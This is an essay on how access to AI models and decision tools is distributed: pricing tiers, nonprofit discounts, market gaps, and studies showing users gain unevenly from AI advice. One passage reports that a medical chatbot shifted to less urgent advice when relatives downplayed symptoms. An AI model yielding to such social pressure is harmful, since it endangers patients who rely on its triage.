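### Models that developers use before anyone else

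A developer can use its own model before customers can, while it tests the model and sets up enough computing power to serve them. Its staff can ask the model to plan prices, prepare for negotiations or help design the next model. The company pays only the running cost, not a retail price, and has no subscription limit. In an article on extreme power concentration for 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar notes that companies already deploy some models without releasing them to the public. Hadshar expects access to the best systems to narrow further if they become more dangerous or if competition weakens.

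Developers can also release models in stages, to limit danger or to serve paying customers first. 爱范儿, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *GPT-6免费开放，重置额度+1* (2026) that OpenAI's first GPT-6 models went mainly to paying customers in September 2026 and reached everyone else the following month.

Outsiders can measure that one-month delay but not how long a company uses a model internally. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who describe AI as a "normal technology", put the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at "at most a few months". They cite open-weight models and the wide sale of access by leading developers. The figure is an estimate used in an argument about export controls, not a measurement, and it would miss any model a developer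 has kept secret. Still, competing developers have been close enough in capability that one that withheld its best model for years would probably lose customers to one that didn't.

### Data, staff and approval

Private records can be a big advantage in a negotiation. Suppose a supermarket chain and a vegetable farmer use the same model to negotiate next year's prices. The chain connects the model to sales records from 2,000 shops and to the prices that 300 other farmers accepted. The farmer gives it three years of invoices. The chain's model can estimate the lowest price the farmer is likely to accept, while the farmer's model has little information beyond those invoices and published averages.

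Sharp and colleagues point out that whoever controls databases and software platforms also controls how AI agents connect to them. Cloud companies, software firms and banks can widen or narrow what other people's agents can do by changing their terms. Users who download an open-weight model no longer depend on its developer, but they are limited by their computing power, engineering and expertise, and large organisations have more of all three. Renting a model avoids the work of running it, but the user may be unable to train it on private data and has little say over when the developer changes it.

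Expert staff also help an organization get more from each dollar. Iyengar's study includes a method that uses a small set of problems with known answers to decide how to divide a budget among models, attempts and checks. It came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible division in every test, whereas every fixed rule of thumb lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. A bank with a data-science team could run a trial like that before a big purchase, but a charity with one part-time IT worker would probably follow a rule of thumb.

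Before connecting a model to confidential records, an organisation has to make sure that the records won't leak and that the connection is legal. Much of the cost of these checks is the same whatever the organisation's size. If a security and legal review costs $200,000, a company with 20,000 employees pays $10 per employee, while a town council with 40 pays $5,000. The council may leave its records unconnected and use the model only to draft letters.

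Large organisations can also be slower to adopt new tools. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that new capabilities affect the economy slowly because companies must turn them into products, organisations must change how they work, and everyone must deal with regulation. A consultant who works alone can switch to a new model within an hour, while a finance ministry may wait months for approval. Rich organisations with few internal checks are best placed to move quickly, and the public would not always choose them to have that advantage.

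### What the money pays builders to build

爱范儿 also reports that the head of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, promised that every day for 28 days the company would release an improvement most users of Codex or ChatGPT Work would notice, and would reset their usage limits on any day it failed to. Together the two products had 40 million active users. A company has an obvious reason to assign its engineers to products that popular rather than to a tool for testing a parliament's pandemic plans, which could hardly attract a thousandth as many users.

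Apart from the number of users, the problem is that private forecasts attract buyers more easily than public ones. A trader who gets a good forecast before anyone else can keep most of the profit from it. A forecast that a region will run short of hospital beds is worth most when everybody can read it, but once it is public, nobody needs to pay. Each hospital, insurer and local authority can therefore wait for another to buy it. Qureshi found only a handful of projects building decision-making tools of the kind 80,000 Hours wants, compared with billions of dollars invested in more broadly capable agents.

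Companies that succeed in the profitable areas can then use their earnings to stay ahead. Sharp and colleagues describe a loop in which a dominant firm uses its private data to run better agents, the agents improve its service, the better service attracts more users, and those users generate more data. Revenue feeds a similar loop among developers, because only a few companies can raise enough capital to train a frontier model.

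This kind of lead grows only if the leader's extra money and data produce more progress than its rivals gain by imitating it. If a competitor can reproduce in four months what took the leader a year, the leader has to keep spending heavily to stay four months ahead. Hadshar worries that AI could speed up AI research so much that the leader pulls away despite this imitation, but acknowledges that the effect may be weak or soon fade.

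### Free tiers, falling prices and competition

The forces that broaden access are at least as easy to observe. In January 2026, Americans paid $8 a month for expanded use of GPT-5.2 Instant, which OpenAI then called its latest model. In August, free users got unlimited text chats with GPT-5.6 Luna, along with a button for harder questions. In October, OpenAI brought GPT-6 to every tier of ChatGPT (Moon, 2026, *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*). ChatGPT then had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to 爱范儿.

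The October update also let the model answer with charts, forms and diagrams whose inputs the user can change. OpenAI's examples included explanations of GDP and probability puzzles. Such a diagram is a modest epistemic tool, but OpenAI released it to over a billion people about a month after the first paying customers got GPT-6.

Companies have good commercial reasons to offer cheap or free agents, which bring in users who may later pay. Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, call subscription plans "highly subsidized" and explain them as a way to win customers. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, had reported in June that a user on a $200 Claude plan could consume $8,000 worth of tokens. They say OpenAI's repeated resets of usage limits helped draw people to Codex. Anthropic repeatedly withdrew planned cuts to its subscriptions because it feared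 a backlash.

People who make full use of such a plan get a bargain, in large part because developers are competing with each other. A developer that pulled far ahead would have less reason to keep offering it. Subsidies on this scale are also easier for companies with huge reserves, so they can broaden access for users while making it harder for smaller developers to compete. Megalaa and colleagues put subscriptions at only about 10 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, with the rest coming from customers who pay in other ways.

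Prices for a fixed level of capability have been falling too, because developers keep finding ways to run models with less computing power. OpenAI attributed the smaller allowance on the $200 plan to its "increasingly efficient models". Sharp and colleagues expect that, if prices keep falling and powerful agents become widely available, a start-up could run operations that used to need many employees. They also cite evidence that ChatGPT has grown rapidly in low- and middle-income countries, far faster than earlier, more technical AI tools. People can use it by typing ordinary sentences, without learning a programming language.

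Price still keeps some people out of the paid tiers. Hadshar notes that more than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. For someone living on $3 a day, the $8 plan would cost nearly three days' income a month, although OpenAI charges less in some countries. The $500 plan would cost more than five months' income each month. A free tier matters a great deal to them if they have a phone and an internet connection and speak a language the model handles well.

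### A rising minimum and a gap at the top

Suppose forecasting tools are scored from 0 to 100, and over a year the best free version goes from 40 to 70 while the best version anywhere goes from 60 to 95. Every free user would be much better off, but the gap would have widened from 20 points to 25. The year would be a success if the goal were to raise the minimum, but a small step back if the goal were parity between rivals.

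Something similar happened with ChatGPT in 2026, although the changes can't be measured on a single scale. The free tier improved greatly, while the price of the most expensive individual plan rose from $200 to $500. Free users got GPT-6 only about a month after paying customers. But the plans also differ in speed and in how much people can use them, and those differences remain when a model becomes free.

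AI models sold under the same name can also differ in quality. OpenAI's price list for businesses includes two GPT-6 models. Ordinary chats use GPT-6 Sol, while the Pro option uses GPT-6 Astra, which was so popular that OpenAI had to stop selling its $200 plan. Everyone could therefore have access to GPT-6 while some users have a stronger version of it.

How much the gap matters depends on the task. Sharp and colleagues suggest that a good-enough tier may serve for most everyday uses where the benefits of a better model taper off. Once a tenant has a correct answer about whether a deposit clause is legal, a system that reasons ten times longer cannot make it more correct. But the gap matters when the tenant bargains over rent with a landlord who has a better agent.

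Sharp and colleagues expect broad access to basic systems but continued inequality in the most valuable uses. The figures from October fit that forecast fairly well. Codex and ChatGPT Work, which handle longer tasks, had 40 million active users, equal to about 3 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly total. Some of the other 97 per cent surely didn't need them. But a free chat is quite different from an agent that can spend an hour on a company's accounts, and counting both as access to AI hides that difference.

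### The objection that the market will do it anyway

The history of AI forecasting gives a good reason to doubt that dedicated efforts to build tools for the public are worthwhile. In 2025, a charity might have thought it worthwhile to build a public forecaster. Soon afterwards, a company's system caught up with the superforecasters, and ordinary chatbots were not far behind. If the charity had taken a year to build its forecaster, a free chatbot might already have been better by the time it finished.

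Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept a good part of this. They expect market forces to produce valuable applications not long after they become feasible, and find it hard to imagine anyone bringing a key one forward by decades. But they reply that "the market has gaps, and needs time to work". Money and talent are still pouring into AI, which they take as a sign that many good opportunities remain. Extra effort might speed up a fashionable and obviously profitable tool by only weeks or months, but it might gain many months or even years for one that earns less, is harder to imagine or faces some other obstacle.

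Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that gaining even a few months could change which of two capabilities arrives first. If governments can reliably verify a ban on a weapon before the weapon exists, they have a chance to sign the ban in time. Software that the next generation of models will make obsolete could still be worth building if it helps during the critical months. Qureshi makes a similar case and warns about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across nearly all mental work. Frontier models will probably become excellent at forecasting and negotiation eventually, but if society waits for that, it may get good decision-making tools only after AGI arrives, which could be too late to prevent a catastrophe.

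Qureshi also points to the delay between inventing something and using it. The technology behind mRNA vaccines was proven in the mid-2000s, but the vaccines arrived in late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic. Earlier investment might have shortened that year of waiting, which did great harm. A sceptic could instead see a market responding quickly to demand, since for years hardly anyone had a pressing reason to buy such a vaccine, and once governments did, companies produced one within a year.

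Forecasting has developed largely as the sceptic would predict, but coordination tools are still immature, and treaty verification has few possible customers. The replies to the sceptic are therefore stronger for coordination and verification tools than for general forecasting tools.

Qureshi, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt write mostly about building tools earlier on this subject, but an earlier tool helps spread power only if the right people use it. If a charity built a planning assistant six months ahead of the market and only one political party adopted it, that party would gain an advantage over its rivals. And if a legislature takes two years to approve new software, a six-month head start may be over before it can use the tool. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt do recommend preparing key institutions to adopt tools quickly, which may do more to broaden access than launching the tools earlier.

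### Could power stay distributed anyway?

Another objection is that access will be unequal but the inequality won't concentrate power. Hadshar describes several ways this could be true. Automating AI research may speed it up only slightly, so that no developer can hold a big lead. Developers may also come to rely less on expensive training and more on computing at the time of use, which would let more companies reach the frontier. Continued competition would then keep improving the models available to consumers.

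If a model's quality depends more on how long it runs, a new developer needs less capital to enter the market, but a user needs more money to get the best results. The gap between customers would widen even as companies became more equal, at least on problems where extra attempts improve the results. Despite these possibilities, Hadshar still thinks extreme concentration is likely enough to be very concerning.

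Kapoor and Narayanan are more confident that society can adapt. They argue that a capability brings economic power only after organisations adopt it, which is slow, and that competitors can often match it within months. But Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes them as expecting AI's downsides to resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, "such as inequality". They expect this familiar kind of inequality, which would still harm the people at the bottom, rather than a sudden seizure of power.

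Their reasoning is also weaker for contests, because slow adoption protects society less when the bodies that check power are the slowest to adopt. They acknowledge that an attacker can do harm without waiting for slow organisational adoption. The same is true of a small group around a president, who can start using a new AI adviser the same afternoon, while a court that might stop them has to go through procurement.

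The two camps are closer on policy than they seem. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan urges governments to promote diffusion, meaning the spread of AI into everyday use, rather than innovation. He also argues that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate power in companies and governments. So someone who rejects Qureshi's fear of a power grab could still support much of the same work.

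### Which tools and users the market is likely to neglect

A company will usually build a tool if the people who benefit from it can pay for it and keep most of the benefit. Coding assistants, sales agents and trading forecasts easily meet that test. General chatbots do too, and the hundreds of millions of people who use them for free will probably continue to get good answers to everyday questions.

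Public forecasting is hard to sell because everyone who reads a forecast can benefit from it, whether or not they paid. Fact-checking has the same problem, since a newspaper's correction also helps people who never bought the newspaper. Neutral mediators and systems for verifying treaties have very few customers, who buy rarely and must all trust the same supplier. A company would find it easier to sell each side a tougher negotiator. Buyers of ethical reasoning tools often can't tell a good product from a bad one, so sellers have little reason to spend money on improving them.

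The market is likely to underserve users who cannot afford the fixed costs of a specialised tool. A local newspaper or a small court can afford a subscription but not the data connections, the security review or staff who can test the answers. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies cannot yet defend themselves against AI-assisted cyberattacks, and that help will not reach them automatically. The same shortage of money and staff would hold back their use of decision-making tools. The market is also likely to underserve speakers of languages with few paying customers, because a developer earns little by making a model work well for them.

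Many legislatures and audit offices have decent budgets, but a country has only one national audit office, and few private customers do similar work. A software company that wants to grow will therefore build for ten thousand sales departments first. A town council negotiating with a data-centre developer will probably have a good free chatbot, but it is much less likely to find a tool on sale that can compare the developer's offer with the confidential terms that other towns accepted.

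## Why the same tool helps some users and not others

A town council that buys the right AI tool still needs at least four things to make better decisions with it: a well-posed question, enough knowledge to judge the answer, authority to act on it, and time. If the council asks whether a proposed data centre is a good idea, it will probably get a general essay. It might learn something by asking who pays for the power line if the developer leaves after five years. A councillor then has to notice if the answer relies on another country's energy law. The council also needs the power to change the contract, and it needs the answer before the vote.

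Experiments have mostly tested the first two needs, and they show that a user can fail at either one with a very good model.

### How a correct answer gets lost

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave medical scenarios written by doctors to 1,298 people in the UK. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

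When the researchers gave the models a full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time. In conversations with participants, the models named one only 66 to 73 per cent of the time. Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of their final answers. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do.

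The first drop came partly from incomplete questions. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely. Sixteen began with a message that left out important information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The second drop came from how users judged the answers. About 34 per cent of the conditions the chatbots suggested were right, compared with 39 per cent of those participants finally listed, so people chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. The models also made mistakes. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

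These were old models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, but the problem has not gone away. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an evaluation of ChatGPT Health in which the system told more than half of emergency patients to see someone within a day or two. When family or friends played down the symptoms in borderline cases, it was also much more likely to change its advice, mostly towards less urgent care. The paper uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's situation and a well-formed question. Doctors close that gap by taking a history. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, a doctor's diagnosis from the referral letter and history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

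### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested AI advice in a 2023 field experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya. Unlike responses to medical scenarios on a screen, the owners' use of the advice could affect their livelihoods. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, published in *Management Science* in 2026, reports the final results. The owners ran farms, food stalls, clothes shops and internet cafés. The median owner was 26 and had been in business for a year.

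The researchers randomly gave 322 owners a GPT-4 assistant that answered through WhatsApp. The other 318 got International Labour Organization business guides, which almost nobody used. All 640 owners reported their revenue and profits three times before the experiment began, and 622 completed all four surveys afterwards.

Few distribution programmes could offer better access than this. The assistant was free and unlimited, and it ran on an app that nearly 90 per cent of Kenyans use. The researchers had spent months adapting it with local owners. They sent reminders, taught users to describe their situation in detail, and warned them that some of the advice might be wrong. Of the 322 people offered the assistant, 275 tried it.

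Otis and colleagues found that the assistant had no detectable effect on average revenue and profits. But owners whose businesses had been performing below the median did nearly 10 per cent worse with the assistant than similar owners without it, while those above the median may have done over 15 per cent better. The evidence is stronger for the loss (p = 0.02) than for the gain (p = 0.09), after correcting for multiple tests.

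The two groups asked the assistant similar numbers of questions about similar subjects, and a statistical model could not predict an owner's group from their messages. They also got similar advice, averaging just under 24 suggestions each. Otis and colleagues concluded that the groups' results differed because owners followed different suggestions. Among weaker owners without the assistant, 39 per cent mentioned discounts or advertising when describing their recent changes. The share was about 12 percentage points higher among weaker owners with it. Stronger owners reported more specific changes, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café. The researchers looked for this explanation after seeing the results, so it is less certain than the finding that the groups' results differed.

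One conversation shows how generic advice can go wrong. A milk seller from the weaker half had raised prices because the supplier had, and was losing customers. The researchers had instructed the assistant to learn about a business before advising it, but it immediately listed five strategies. When the seller asked for more about flexible pricing, the assistant's suggestions included a free litre for anyone who bought ten. Suppose milk sells for 100 shillings a litre and costs the seller 90. The profit on ten litres is 100 shillings, and giving away a litre reduces it to 10. The offer makes sense only if it brings in a great many new customers, and a seller who thinks in margins would see that at once.

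### Why call-centre workers had the opposite experience

Earlier studies had given good reason to expect AI to help the weakest users most. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant. With the assistant, the workers resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced workers gained 30 per cent, while the most skilled gained a little speed and lost a little quality. Workers with two months' experience did as well with the assistant as those with more than six months' experience did without it. Experiments with programmers, law students, consultants and office writers had found similar patterns.

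Otis and colleagues suggest that the difference is in the mix of advice. On a narrow task, an AI system's suggestions tend to be nearly all useful or nearly all harmful, so it matters little which ones the user picks. The advice to Kenyan owners was mixed, and the owners had to sort it. The tasks also differed in other ways that made the support workers' job easier:

| | Customer support | Kenyan businesses |
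|---|---|---|
| Who poses the question | Nobody has to, because the system follows the customer's chat | The owner, in a text message |
| Range of problems | One company's software | Anything from crop pests to bad debts |
| When the system knows little | It may make no suggestion | It still gives three to five |
| When the user learns if the advice worked | Usually during the chat | Weeks or months later |

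Some decision-making tools are closer to the left-hand column. A fact-checker that runs automatically on a politician's speech doesn't require its user to ask anything, and a forecasting tool answers questions that have clear outcomes. Advice on strategy belongs in the right-hand column, because a council that asks how to improve its deal with a developer will get a list of plausible ideas, some of them bad for that town.

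### Forecasting with an assistant

Forecasting is a good test of decision-making because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, an experiment from the GPT-4 era, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had 991 people answer six forecasting questions with an AI assistant. People with a frontier model were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than people with a weaker model that gave no forecasts. This held even when the researchers told the frontier model to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen. They found no consistent sign that weaker forecasters gained more. One unusual question had a large effect on the results, though, and without it the frontier assistant had a clearer lead over the version told to be overconfident.

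*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) looked at how people used AI as well as whether they had it. Participants in Berkeley worked in teams of three on questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet real money on events, and each participant entered their own forecasts. Some teams had one of four models, ranging from small open-weight ones to Gemini 3 Pro. Ming scored forecasts by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, multiplied by 100. Lower scores are better, and someone who always said 50 per cent would score 25.

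| Forecaster | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the model to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| The four models alone, on average | – | 5.5 |
| Market prices | – | 3.5 |

The 42 people with AI averaged about 13.6, hardly better than those without it. As in Kenya, a small average effect concealed large gains and losses. People who used the model to confirm a guess did worse than they would have by answering 50 per cent every time. Intelligence test scores did not predict who would do well with AI. People who were better at seeing another person's perspective did somewhat better, and people who were more curious or intellectually humble also tended to do better.

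Ming calls this study a pilot, and two of the groups had only nine people each. She also sorted participants into groups after watching how they worked, so the way they used the model may not have caused their results. And anyone could have nearly matched the market without any reasoning by looking up its public prices. The result justifies studying how people use these tools, but it is weak evidence for deciding who should get them.

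### Groups that share a tool

AI can also help a group reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, a 2024 paper from Google DeepMind, describes experiments with an AI mediator. Each member of a group wrote an opinion on a political question. The mediator drafted a statement meant to win wide support and revised it after members criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those that human mediators wrote, and their views often moved closer together. They needed little skill, because they gave their opinions and the system did the drafting. However, a group can agree and still make a bad decision.

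People are more likely to make the same mistake if they all consult the same model. If each person's estimate has error variance σ² and any two people's errors have correlation ρ, the average of *n* estimates has error variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). Suppose 100 people estimate the cost of a flood barrier, and each is typically off by $10 million. If their errors are independent, ρ is zero and their average is typically off by $1 million. If they all use one chatbot and ρ rises to 0.5, their average is typically off by about $7 million, and adding another thousand people would barely reduce that error.

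The chatbot could still be worth having if it makes each person more accurate. Suppose it cuts everyone's typical error to $4 million but makes those errors identical. A committee of six would be slightly better off with it, because the average of six independent guesses would typically be off by $4.1 million. With seven or more members, the average of independent guesses would be more accurate. Real people's errors are never fully independent, because they read the same newspapers, so the threshold would be higher in practice.

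Schoenegger and colleagues looked for this loss of variety among their forecasters and did not consistently find it, though they used only six questions. Studies of AI models working together do show that variety helps. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) found that forecasts improved when three different frontier models reviewed one another's work, but not when copies of one model did. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that a weaker forecaster whose errors are independent can contribute more to a group than a stronger one who makes the same errors as the others.

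This matters most for institutions that check each other. If a ministry's chatbot fails to mention the risk of an unused power line, an opposition office that asks the same chatbot will probably miss it too. Equal access would then have made the opposition a worse check on the ministry. Buying from a second supplier would help, although Iyengar's tests showed that different models can also fail on the same problems.

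### Relying on the only adviser available

Sharp and colleagues expect people with few alternatives to depend most on AI, which is worrying given the Kenyan results. The experiment shows that the same amount of use can do more harm to people who are already struggling. It doesn't show that they rely on AI more, since the weaker owners did not use the assistant noticeably more than the stronger ones. But an owner without an accountant in the family has only the assistant to ask whether the free litre is a good idea.

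Sharp and colleagues also argue that dependence is avoidable if AI agents explain their reasoning and build up their users' skills. The call centre offers some support for this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that when technical faults took the assistant offline, workers who had used it were still more productive than before they got it. Those who had followed its suggestions most closely kept the largest gains, so they had apparently learned from it.

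A tool that teaches may be hard to sell, however. Ming gave another 30 people a model that asked them questions instead of answering theirs. Nine of them reasoned back and forth with it, a somewhat larger share than in the main groups, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Users rated their satisfaction at about 1 or 2 out of 10.

### What a programme has to supply besides a login

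One Laptop per Child, a non-profit project that designed cheap computers for schoolchildren, is a cautionary example from before AI. Peru's government distributed its laptops to rural primary schools, and researchers compared randomly chosen schools that received them with others that did not. After 15 months, the schools with the laptops had 1.18 computers per pupil, compared with 0.12 in the others, but their pupils did no better in mathematics or language. In *Laptops in the Long Run*, Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025) followed schools for ten years and still found no academic gains, although pupils became better at using computers. Teachers had received some training but made little use of the laptops in class.

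Both programmes gave people a tool but left the hardest part to them. In Peru, that was working the laptops into lessons. In Kenya, it was telling good advice from bad, for which a short lesson and a warning were not enough. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot, unlike a laptop, answers questions.

David Holtz, one of the researchers on the Kenyan study, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence human coaches can help people sort AI advice. He estimates that the assistant costs only a few dollars per person once built. Coaches would cost far more. If a login cost $5 and a coach another $45, a budget of $100,000 would pay for 20,000 logins, or for 2,000 logins with a coach. If the Kenyan averages held, providing 20,000 logins would produce no overall gain and would leave the weaker half of users poorer. If only that half got coaches, the same budget would cover about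 3,600 people. Because the Kenyan experiment did not test coaching, a programme should try it on a small group first.

For a town council, the equivalent of a coach might be an analyst shared with ten other councils, who helps phrase the questions and checks the answers against what happened elsewhere. The programme would also have to find out whether the council can act on what it learns. If councillors receive a contract on Monday and vote on Wednesday, a rule giving them four weeks to read it could help them more than a better model.

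### Will better models make skill matter less?

Much of this evidence comes from obsolete models, and a newer one might ask the milk seller what a litre costs before recommending a discount. That would help weaker owners most, since they struggle to filter out bad suggestions. Sharp and colleagues expect specialised technical skill to matter less as people learn to delegate complicated tasks in ordinary language.

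In programming, people outside software jobs succeed with an AI coding agent almost as often as people in them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. People in software jobs reached a verified success, with evidence such as passing tests, in about 30 per cent of sessions, compared with 26 per cent for people in other jobs. Amateurs can build good forecasting tools too. Seven of the ten best bot makers in a tournament Metaculus held in early 2026 were hobbyists.

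Knowing the subject still made a large difference in Anthropic's data. On similar tasks, novices reached verified success 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for people with at least intermediate knowledge. When a session ran into trouble, novices were about three times as likely to give up without producing any code. The size of this gap is uncertain because Claude judged both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, and a session that goes badly can make the user look less expert. Intermediates did nearly as well as experts, which is encouraging for training courses. An accountant, for example, can know the rules a program must follow without being an expert in accounting.

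As models improve, users can also do well by accepting the answer. Ming's participants would have scored better as a group if they had entered the models' own forecasts. A 2024 review of more than 100 experiments, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found that people working with AI did worse on average than AI alone. Deferring to a tool with a good record is often sensible when the question has a clear outcome, and it takes very little skill.

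An AI tool works less well when the answer depends on facts the user hasn't mentioned or on what the user wants. A model cannot account for a town's only substation flooding every spring unless someone mentions it or supplies the records. Only the town can decide how many jobs would make up for a higher electricity bill.

A better model also doesn't give users more authority or time, and it may even leave them with less time. If a developer can produce a 300-page impact assessment overnight, and every objector can produce one in reply, a council with three staff has far more to read before the same vote. The council could use its own AI tool to summarise the documents, but staff would then have to judge whether the summary had left out something important, such as a power line.

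## Paying for access and for tools the market neglects

Funders can pay for a town council's subscription, for the computing behind a long analysis, or for someone to build a tool that no company expects to profit from, though they can't give the council more time before a vote. They need to know which of these three the council lacks, because free subscriptions won't help much if the right tool doesn't exist.

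### Cheaper seats for nonprofits

The big developers fund one subsidy themselves by giving nonprofits discounts. OpenAI launched its scheme in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024) and has offered up to 75 per cent off since February 2026. In July, according to OpenAI, nonprofits paid $8 a month for each ChatGPT Business user with annual billing, or $10 with monthly billing. Anthropic's *Claude for Nonprofits* also offers up to 75 per cent off, along with a free course and connections to databases of donors and charities.

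Many of the bodies that check power don't qualify for nonprofit discounts. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Getting Started with Claude for Nonprofits* listed charities, schools and some clinics as eligible, and government agencies, political organisations, universities and most hospitals as ineligible. In the data-centre example, the finance ministry would have had to pay full price, as would the opposition's research office if it counted as a political organisation. The local newspaper could have got the discount only if it had charitable status and bought at least five seats.

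The discounted seats, at $8 a month for small teams and $10 for larger organisations, also left out Claude Opus 4.5, although larger customers could ask for it. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, which got worse prices for its users than Opus did in Project Deal. Nonprofits could therefore get a useful assistant cheaply but still have a weaker one than the companies they negotiate with.

University of Maryland's *Claude Team for Scientists* describes a discount that gives research groups of up to 25 people standard seats for free and premium seats for $15 a month, compared with the usual $20 and $100. The offer runs for an initial 12 months and covers natural sciences, mathematics, computer science and engineering, so a political scientist who studies lobbying would not be eligible.

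### A budget for a 50-person watchdog

Suppose a charity with 50 staff checks public contracts for waste and corruption. Discounted seats for everyone, at $10 a month each, would cost $6,000 a year. The same $6,000 would buy five premium seats for a year at the ordinary price of $100 a month each.

Fifty cheap seats make sense if most of the staff ask short questions, but five premium seats are better if a few investigators do nearly all the long analyses, because heavy users soon hit a cheap plan's limits. O'Malley (2026), in *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, describes a $20 ChatGPT plan that stopped answering for hours or days once the allowance ran out. Five times the usage would have cost $100 a month. The watchdog could give everyone a cheap seat and upgrade the people who keep running out. But in the Kenyan experiment, owners who did worse with the assistant used it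 about as much as those who did better, so a manager should also check whether the heavy users are finding more bad contracts.

If the watchdog wants an AI agent to work through contracts by itself, it will probably have to pay by the token. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes. Rereading text stored from an earlier step costs only $0.20 per million tokens, which helps because an agent rereads the same documents many times.

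Suppose checking one contract takes 500,000 tokens of new reading, 5 million tokens of rereading and 125,000 tokens of writing. The new reading costs $4, the rereading $1 and the writing $5, so each run costs $10, ignoring any charge for storing the text. A second run might catch something the first missed, so the watchdog may want to check each contract several times.

| Agent runs per month | Runs, per year | 50 seats, per year | Runs as share of total |
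|---|---|---|---|
| 20 contracts, checked once | $2,400 | $6,000 | 29% |
| 50 contracts, checked once | $6,000 | $6,000 | 50% |
| 20 contracts, checked ten times | $24,000 | $6,000 | 80% |
| 100 contracts, checked ten times | $120,000 | $6,000 | 95% |

The runs cost as much as the seats once the watchdog starts one run a month per staff member. Beyond that point, the price of a seat matters less as the number of runs grows. At 1,000 runs a month, cutting the seat price from $20 to $10 would save $6,000 out of $132,000, or less than 5 per cent. OpenAI's nonprofit discount does not apply to its API, the service that an organisation's own software uses to send requests to a model.

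The cost of a run is also hard to predict from a price list. Anthropic cut its price per token by 20 per cent between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, but CloudZero, which sells software for managing cloud costs, reports that independent testing found the cost per task roughly doubled at maximum effort. If the watchdog had based its annual budget on Fable 5.1's costs and then switched to Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, its money would have lasted about half as long.

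Usage credits, a prepaid allowance for computing, would help this watchdog far more than cheaper seats. A developer can donate them or a foundation can buy them. Anthropic's AI for Science programme awards grants on merit to research projects that need more capacity than a seat provides, and a similar programme for auditors and investigative reporters would suit the watchdog well. But credits are of little use without someone who can set up the agent. An organisation that has reorganised its work around 1,000 runs a month can also end up worse off when the credits run out, because it then has to find $10,000 a month to continue.

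The watchdog could cut the bill itself by using a cheaper model to screen the 100 contracts for $1 each, then having Fable 5.2 check the ten most suspicious ones ten times each. The month would cost $1,100 instead of $10,000, but the charity would miss any bad contract that the cheaper model failed to flag. Staff also have to read the results. At 15 minutes per run, the original 1,000 runs would take 250 hours, which at $50 an hour costs $12,500, more than the computing. A grant that covers only AI would leave the charity to pay for that staff time.

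### What cheaper internet did for American schools

The United States has subsidised internet access for schools and libraries since 1998 through the E-Rate programme. It pays 20 to 90 per cent of the cost, with the largest discounts for schools in poor areas. The money comes from charges on telecommunications companies, which generally pass them on to their customers.

In *The Impact of Internet Subsidies in Public Schools* (2006), economists Austan Goolsbee and Jonathan Guryan estimated that by 2000 about two-thirds more California classrooms had internet connections than would have had them without the subsidy. They found no measurable effect on pupils' test scores, though two years is not long for teachers to change how they teach. Hazlett, Schwall and Wallsten (2019) studied North Carolina high schools over a longer period and also found no gains.

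E-Rate succeeded at getting schools connected, and schools may have good reasons to want the internet besides raising test scores. But counting connections would have badly misled anyone trying to judge whether the program improved learning. Counting AI subscriptions could easily mislead funders in the same way. A funder of the watchdog should count the bad contracts the watchdog finds, and preferably compare that number with what a similar organisation finds without the funding.

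E-Rate's sliding scale is worth copying because it gives more help to those who can afford less. Anthropic's published seat prices, by contrast, are the same for a rich foundation and a struggling food bank. E-Rate also requires schools to pay at least a tenth of the cost themselves, which gives them some reason not to order things they won't use.

### A subscription for everyone

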